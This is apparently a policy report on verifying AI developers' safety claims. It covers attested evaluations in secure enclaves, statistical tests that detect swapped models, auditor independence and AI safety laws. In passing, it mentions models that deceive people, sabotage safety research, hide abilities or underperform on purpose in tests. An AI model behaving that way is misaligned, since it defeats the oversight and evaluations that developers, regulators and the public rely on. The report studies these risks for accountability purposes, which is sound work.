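1. If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer compresses it inside one. The enclave attests that the smaller version came from the original.
2. The developer and the auditor check the enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with an attestation linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The attestation goes into a public log.
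3. When a customer uses the model, another enclave checks that it has the logged hash and attaches an attestation to each answer.

A developer could use the same protocol for its own tests by supplying the questions as well as the model.

The prototype ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had to run the model on CPUs instead of a GPU. The compressed model generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The cost of 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Switching from a GPU to CPUs multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled it again.

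The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model, partly because the two set-ups also had different context lengths. Their rates of toxic answers were closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A compressed model's score is only an estimate of the full model's, even with a perfect attestation.

GPUs with built-in protection have since removed most of the slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1–3% and standard set-ups by 30–40%. The researchers, who work for Confidential.ai, did not test the protection's security.

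Google has tried this approach on one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the outside testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, used prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an earlier trial, run by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, used only public material.

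*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, acknowledges several weaknesses in it. The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user, but the cloud provider was Google, the company whose model was being tested. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The testers couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, a limitation that AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders couldn't confirm the published hashes of the enclave's operating system because they couldn't rebuild it exactly.

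The pilot is therefore better evidence that enclaves can prevent accidental leaks than that they could stop a determined developer from cheating. The report doesn't give the model's scores, so readers can't compare them with results from ordinary tests.

Even without these weaknesses, users would have to trust the hardware manufacturer. If the manufacturer's secret keys leaked, someone could forge attestations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But this gives attackers more places to steal the weights or questions from, and researchers have already found ways to attack some enclaves.

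Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review have become a bigger bottleneck than running the enclave. This work is hard to reuse because, according to *Cove*, a paper on audits involving several parties, researchers have so far built a custom protocol for each kind of audit. The pilot also used only one GPU, while the largest models need many connected GPUs.

### Checking which model the public gets

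A proven test result helps customers only if they are using the tested model. South and colleagues imagine a vendor that reports safety results for a model whose safety training reduced its performance, then serves a version without that training. They suggest letting customers challenge the vendor to prove that the committed model could have produced a particular answer. If the vendor used another model for 10% of its answers, 30 random challenges would include at least one of those answers about 96% of the time. The vendor could still pass a challenge if the committed model would have given the same answer.

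Safeguards outside the model need a separate check. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* uses an enclave to prove that an agent's response came after a particular open-source safeguard ran. This would expose a company that advertised a safeguard it didn't use, but it doesn't show that the safeguard works.

These methods require the provider's cooperation. Statistical tests can instead look for differences between the public service's answers and those of a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a comparison of two samples of text, A and B. One version of the test calculates

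D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2S(A, B)

where S is the average similarity between answers, measured by how many tokens match in the same positions. If the same model wrote both samples under the same settings, D should be close to zero. The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time. If the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the samples differ, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

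Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to detect when providers had substituted models whose numbers were stored less precisely to save money. On smaller models, the equality test always caught less than 20% of real substitutions and usually caught about 5%, which is no more often than it would flag honest providers. Classifiers trained on 10,000 samples from each version did no better than guessing, although earlier work had found such classifiers about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. The probabilities of individual tokens gave stronger evidence, but some companies didn't supply them.

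Honest providers can also fail such tests if they use a different temperature or system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this. It gives each answer a score for how surprising the claimed model would find its wording:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

Here sₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to token t. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of sₜ when the claimed model itself chooses the token. The tester adjusts the temperature until the batch's average score is about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If more answers do so than honest settings would produce, another model probably wrote some of them.

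With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. In the main short-answer experiments, adapted versions of the equality test and the rank-based test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected nothing. The rank-based test aims to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic so that providers can't give them special treatment.

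API-TAIL did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one experiment with ordinary user settings, it never caught a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. This is a serious weakness for checking safety claims, because developers are especially likely to serve a version slightly older or newer than the one they tested.

The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. For closed models, they can compare a reseller with the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this and found that one unofficial reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's on two benchmarks. The paper also notes that passing the test would not certify a reseller as honest.

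This comparison can't show whether the official service runs the version described in the system card. To check that, an auditor could save answers from the tested version and later compare them with the public service's answers. A difference wouldn't necessarily mean the developer was dishonest. Fable 5, for example, openly passes some questions to a weaker model, and an identity test might flag those answers.

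### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof of Meta's buffer-overflow score would not have revealed the weak elicitation that Glazunov and Brand exposed. It could have confirmed the settings Meta used, but someone would still have had to judge whether they were good enough.

South and colleagues warn that a proof also would not reveal whether the developer had trained the model specifically to do well on the benchmark. Such a model would pass every check if customers got the same one.

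Proofs also don't reveal unfavourable runs. The hypothetical developer that tried six sets of requests could prove all six scores and publish only the best. If the developer had to register each test in a public log before running it, readers could see which results were missing, unless the developer had first tried all six sets privately and registered only the one that scored best. To rule this out, auditors would need to monitor all the company's computing, which is closer to the highest assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible.

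If the questions are secret, readers also have to trust the people who wrote them and, in some tests, the people who mark the answers. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff marked the model's answers, and the enclave could not attest to their judgement.

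## Keeping auditors independent

Even if a developer can prove that it ran a test, someone still has to choose the questions, grade the difficult answers and interpret the results. An outside evaluator can do this, but the developer usually picks the evaluator, grants it access and sets the deadline. The developer may also pay the evaluator and control what it publishes. Brundage and colleagues note that these arrangements typically rest on custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

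### How a report can soften without a lie

Suppose the invented developer wants an outsider to confirm that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and asks two firms for proposals. One would send 500 single messages. The other would have a persistent attacker hold long conversations with the model. The developer hires the first firm. Both firms are honest, but the developer has avoided the test more likely to embarrass it.

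Pay matters most in judgement calls. Perhaps ten of the 495 answers that passed are borderline, because the model declined but added some useful detail. If the firm counts them as refusals, the rate stays at 99%, and if it counts them as failures, the rate falls to 97%. A firm that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to count all ten as refusals, and it can defend each decision. Its staff may not notice that the contract is influencing them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

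Limits on what an auditor can access, test or publish can make its report misleadingly reassuring. A firm with only an API key can truthfully write that it found no evidence of unpublished test runs, even though it had no way to look for them. With ten days left before launch, it may drop its tests in other languages and list them as future work. The developer may then ask it to remove examples of harmful answers for security reasons. That can be a fair request, but if the firm then reports only "a small number of failures", readers won't learn that all of them concerned biological weapons.

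METR has described some of these pressures in its own work. It says that needing good working relationships with companies affected the design of its Frontier Risk Report, including its decision to let companies drop out silently. That was a serious concession, because if a company had left after seeing bad results, the public might never have known that it took part. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting the companies' redactions, and some details that supported its main claims were redacted without a specific note to readers.

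Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR takes no money from Anthropic but relies on the company for access, so it had some reason to soften its criticism.

### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

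Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor despite strict formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

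Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions under a new system for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

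Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same surprise checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

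"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but according to the back-checks, 59% did. A false reading slightly under the limit was convenient because it kept the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely, but the remaining gap between 39% and 14% indicates that some continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant neither chose nor paid them, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the new system.

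About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. This result is less solid than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues plausibly attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, which left other plants with less to fear from an honest report.

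The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. A simple inequality shows why the parts may need one another. An auditor gains from a lenient report when

ΔP × V > c × L

where ΔP is the amount by which leniency raises its chance of future work, V is the value of that work, c is the chance that someone catches the false report, and L is what the auditor then loses. Random assignment pushed ΔP towards zero, back-checks raised c, and the accuracy bonus raised L. Higher pay without checks would probably have done little, because auditors could have pocketed the money and carried on as before. Reported pollution did jump when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

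Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Plants still pay the auditors, but at a fixed price.

### A field with few auditors and few clients

There is no reason to expect the same percentages in AI, because the evaluators at METR and Apollo, unlike the auditors in the trial, are not selling reports for less than the cost of the measurements. The trial is better evidence of which way the pressure pushes auditors, and how much changing their incentives can reduce it, than of how biased AI evaluations are now.

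In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants. In AI, a handful of companies build the most capable models, and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has twelve members (Bak-Coleman, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026). If an official removed the members that lacked the right expertise or had ties to the developer, only one or two might be left to choose from at random.

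Occasional back-checks also deter less when each auditor does few audits. If every report has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who files 15 false reports has a 96% chance of facing at least one, while an auditor who files two has a 36% chance. A scheme for AI would therefore need to check most audits. Back-checking a refusal score is practical, since a second team can regrade the answers and send new requests. It is harder to back-check a conclusion such as "the risk of sabotage is low", on which two careful teams can honestly disagree.

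A small market might have one advantage, because an auditor with a few well-known clients has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument, but add that even very concentrated markets in the US have failed to keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This finding is discouraging for AI, because the credit-rating market is a closer parallel to it than the Gujarat audit market.

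Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that refused an audit. Assigning an evaluator to an AI developer would achieve little if the developer could refuse the evaluation.

### What AI evaluators do now

METR and Apollo Research have nearly opposite policies on money. METR relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by frontier-company employees or at their direction. But it uses large amounts of free computing credits from the companies, and OpenAI supplied the credits for METR's inquiry into OpenAI's own agents. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) states this in its subheading. Credits can't pay salaries, so they are a weaker inducement than cash, but an evaluator that needs them would still struggle without them.

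Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and says it generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses work if payment depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator hoping for another contract still has a reason to please the client. METR's policy removes that pressure but leaves METR dependent on donors and, like Apollo, on companies' willingness to give it access.

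The AI Evaluator Forum has urged frontier companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators and has a standard for independence called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in the standard. For example, one checklist question covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

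This gap has already mattered. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures for this, so METR did tell readers about the talks. The Frontier Risk Report also credits a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it assessed, but its checklist omits the earlier job.

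AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the assessor, but it doesn't expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. Goodfire, one of the outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. The public announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

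Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic, and none of these cases shows that an auditor's ties changed a finding. But the gaps exist, and other fields have rules that would close them.

Bak-Coleman also objects that many of the Forum's members share staff and funders, including charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have given large sums to AI safety. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some evaluators have come under attack for their ties to the movement. Such ties could distort findings in either direction, since a donor who fears AI may welcome alarming results and one who owns shares in a developer may prefer reassuring ones. Evaluators should therefore disclose their donors' relevant investments as well as their own, which, according to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 does not require.

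Publication rights vary by project. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR let each company approve which non-public evidence appeared, but gave it no editorial control. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a notice, not for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and assessed the scope and materiality of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, and whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest in transparency. More evaluators could do this, so that readers who can't see the redacted text can learn whether an outsider thought the redactions were justified.

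### Changing who chooses, pays and oversees

No single remedy deals with every form of dependence.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Market-rate fee, whatever the result | Reward for a favourable finding | Hope of repeat work |
| Donations | Need for the developer's money | Donors' interests; need for access |
| Pooled or state funding | Need for the developer's money | Shopping for a lenient evaluator |
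| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Limits on access and time |
| Cooling-off period | Loyalty to a past or future employer | Fees and access |
| Accreditation and oversight | Careless or dishonest work | Influence over the overseer |
| Legal protection for uninvited research | Need for the developer's permission | Lack of private evidence |

Pooled funding and outside assignment work best together. If developers paid into a pool but still chose their evaluators, evaluators could still win business by being known as lenient. An AI scheme could collect a levy from the largest developers and assign each an evaluator for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest such longer terms for complex settings, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. Outside assignment would be a radical change, since in every audit market they knew of, the audited party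 hired its own auditor.

Smaller changes could come sooner. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing. They also want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Evaluators could also be paid in advance, an arrangement credit-rating agencies accepted in a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general. An evaluator paid in advance can't lose that fee by reporting unfavourable results, though it can still lose the next contract.

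In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which begins an accreditation system in which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations". By January 2028, the agency must set the criteria and a procedure for suspending organisations over problems such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept reasonable market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the results. They must also report changes in their relevant funding every year. These rules are close to Apollo's policy and let the developer choose its assessor.

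A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have barred registered auditors from examining a company in which they held a separate financial interest. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) lists conflicts of interest among the problems California is still working through. The main weakness of the state's approach is that SB 813 does not require developers to undergo audits. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, describes it as a voluntary framework.

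Accreditation means little if nobody checks the auditors' later work. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from government. Such a body could also run the back-checks that Gujarat's original system lacked. Under the accounting board, however, public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former chairs of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors periodically, but the reform did not pass.

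Uninvited researchers escape most of these pressures, because the developer doesn't choose them, pay them or edit their findings. But someone who sends a model 500 harmful requests can look like an attacker, and the developer can close the account or threaten legal action. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a *safe harbor*, a legal protection for good-faith safety research that applies only if the researcher follows established practices. They want it narrow enough that people harmed by careless testing could still seek compensation. A safe harbor would let outsiders contradict a developer's public claims without asking its permission, though it wouldn't reveal unpublished test runs.

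### Objections to stricter rules

Strict rules could exclude the people who understand the technology best, because many of them have worked for a frontier developer and a four-year wait would be a long time in AI. A narrower rule could let them advise but not decide. Bak-Coleman describes how two US heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing company join a panel's discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain the company's logs to an audit team without deciding which answers count as failures. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when no organisation has all the necessary skills.

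A new overseer could fall under the influence of the industry it oversees. Under SB 813, the working groups that advise on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The engineers have knowledge that the state needs, but their employers have a stake in the rules. Gujarat reduced a similar risk by using back-checkers who were certified for a different class of plant and so could not compete for the auditors' clients. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers and auditors might start to collude if the system ran longer than their two-year trial.

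Cost is a stronger objection for small developers. Even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost at least $300,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be ruinous for a start-up. A levy based on revenue would fall mostly on the largest companies, and lawmakers could exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier. SB 813 also requires the state to accept, where practicable, audits companies have already obtained to meet similar requirements elsewhere.

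Independence alone can't fix a badly designed assessment system. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, warns that such a system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

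California's law, SB 813, could create a similar problem. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. If that standard covered only single messages, an independent auditor could accurately report favourable results, and the developer could then cite them against a family whose child came to harm after months of conversation with the model.

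## What AI laws and pledges require of safety reports

California's accreditation scheme for AI auditors is voluntary, so the obligations of a developer that never hires an auditor come from other laws. Those laws combine four duties. Under a duty to test, the hypothetical developer would have to measure how its model responds to harmful requests, and under a duty to publish, it would have to report the 99%. Under a duty to be truthful, it could not invent the figure or present it misleadingly. Under a duty to admit an outside checker, it would have to let someone else read the 500 answers.

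California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. At the federal level, the US has only a pledge and proposals. The pledge is a White House accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The main proposal for independent checks is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties.

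| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | White House accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties began August 2025 and fines August 2026; Code is voluntary | Voluntary | Bill |
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Six signatories | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; duties grow with revenue and spending |
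| Test | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes, using state-of-the-art methods | Monitor model safety | As the framework provides, subject to federal minimum rules |
| Publish | Framework, and a report on each new model | Framework, and a report on each new model | Full report to the regulator; public summary where needed | Roadmap for safety controls | Framework, model reports and redacted audits |
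| Be truthful | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; good-faith exception | Similar ban | No incorrect or misleading replies to the regulator's formal requests | Not among the four commitments | No knowingly false statements in model reports; good-faith exception |
| Admit an outside checker | No, but the report must say how far outsiders took part | No, but the report must say how far outsiders took part | Regulator may evaluate; Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Hire an external auditor | Yearly audit for large developers; continuing assessment for the largest |
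| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | $1 million per violation per day |

### California and New York

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must describe how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside involvement.

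The statute doesn't set a minimum number of test questions, a grading rule or a standard of elicitation. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, which they are then legally required to follow. This gives them an incentive to be vague, because a detailed promise is easier to break. For example, a company that commits to 500 requests, ten attempts each and an outside grader violates the law if it misses any of the three, but it could hardly violate a promise of "appropriate testing".

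SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law could therefore cover a misleading refusal rate for requests about biological weapons, but probably not one for requests about illegal drugs.

A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban also applies outside the required reports, so it could cover a launch announcement or an interview. Suppose the hypothetical developer cited its 99% rate as proof that it had the risk from biological weapons under control, when all five failures came from the 20 requests on that subject. The rate would be correct, but the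 state would have a reasonable case that the statement was misleading.

The law exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest mistake isn't exempt if nobody could reasonably have believed the claim. The statute doesn't specify how much evidence makes a belief reasonable. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about risk also applies to smaller developers.

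Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened California's AI safety bill before it passed. An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. The final law requires a company only to describe its use of outside parties, so a company may lawfully report that it used none if that is true and consistent with its own safety framework.

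New York's lawmakers first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act drops that ban and follows California's approach to frameworks and reports. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services, but it adds little about the quality of tests.

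### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about six weeks when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

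The Midas Project argued that this rating of high cybersecurity risk required OpenAI, under its own framework, to have safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its own plan, which SB 53 forbids.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Whether a developer is clarifying its framework or changing it matters legally, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material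 change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Even if OpenAI's reading was right, the company still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field on autonomous tasks. I think the autonomy question was the more important half of the dispute, because OpenAI's safeguards depended on a measurement it admitted was indirect. SB 53 gives the state little basis for judging that measurement beyond whether OpenAI's statement about it was reasonable and made in good faith.

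Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation led to no public ruling on either point. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He summed up its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

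### Europe's standard for the tests

The EU's AI Act regulates the tests more directly. A company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make the model fail. The company must also assess and reduce the risks, and document its tests and their results.

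The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains what this means in practice. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and other companies must show compliance another way.

Signatories agree to run scientifically rigorous and reproducible evaluations, and to elicit as much of a model's ability as its likely misusers could. Meta's original buffer-overflow test, which gave the model no tools or room to reason, would have had trouble meeting that standard. Signatories must also account for the possibility that a model underperforms on purpose.

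The Code also calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators to test the model as well as the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company may skip outside evaluation of a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through a full assessment. It may also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

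The exception for similar models is reasonable for minor updates, but it relies partly on a comparison of benchmark scores. If the company elicits the new model's abilities poorly, the model may look no more dangerous than the old one, and the company may then skip the outside test that could have exposed the mistake. The second exception also matters in practice because qualified evaluators are scarce.

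Most of the evidence goes to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. A signatory's report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. In the invented 500-request test, five examples would have only about a 5% chance of including any of the five failures. But the regulator could still see what kind of requests the developer used, which Reed and colleagues couldn't learn from Anthropic's private weapons test.

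The public may see much less than regulators do. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. A European regulator may therefore have better evidence than a reader in California, who may have better evidence than a reader in Europe.

The Act's duty to be truthful also mainly covers what companies tell the regulator. The Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Unlike California's law, the Act's rules for these models do not ban misleading public statements, so a misleading launch announcement falls largely under general consumer-protection law. But the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its fines are also much larger than California's. A company with a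 worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments to rules like these. A June 2026 executive order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days.

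In the September accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia promised to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, bring in independent external auditors, and have an independent committee review the findings. When the companies signed, the White House was still considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

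The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies then agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

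A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since the commitments don't set a date for finishing an audit. The commitments are still voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but not a fine under the accord.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a more basic gap. It doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, another could give full access to a firm with no ties to it, and both could claim to have kept the same promise. Desai proposes accreditation as one remedy and runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter qualifications. The criticism is still sound, because the problems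 in earlier audits came from the same terms that the accord leaves undefined.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with outside evaluators before the December announcement, so they might have had little left to do to meet the pledge, depending on what counts as an "external auditor". The pledged audits also cover the companies' safety controls, so an audit could meet the pledge without checking any published benchmark scores.

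### Audits in the FRONTIER Act and in California

The FRONTIER Act, a proposed bill, includes many of the missing terms. It would require a yearly independent audit of any developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, but could not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depended on the audit's findings. The developer would have to publish the audit report and explain any redactions.

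This yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "confirmation." A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. Federal minimum requirements would limit how weak a framework could be, but the Commerce Department would still have to write them.

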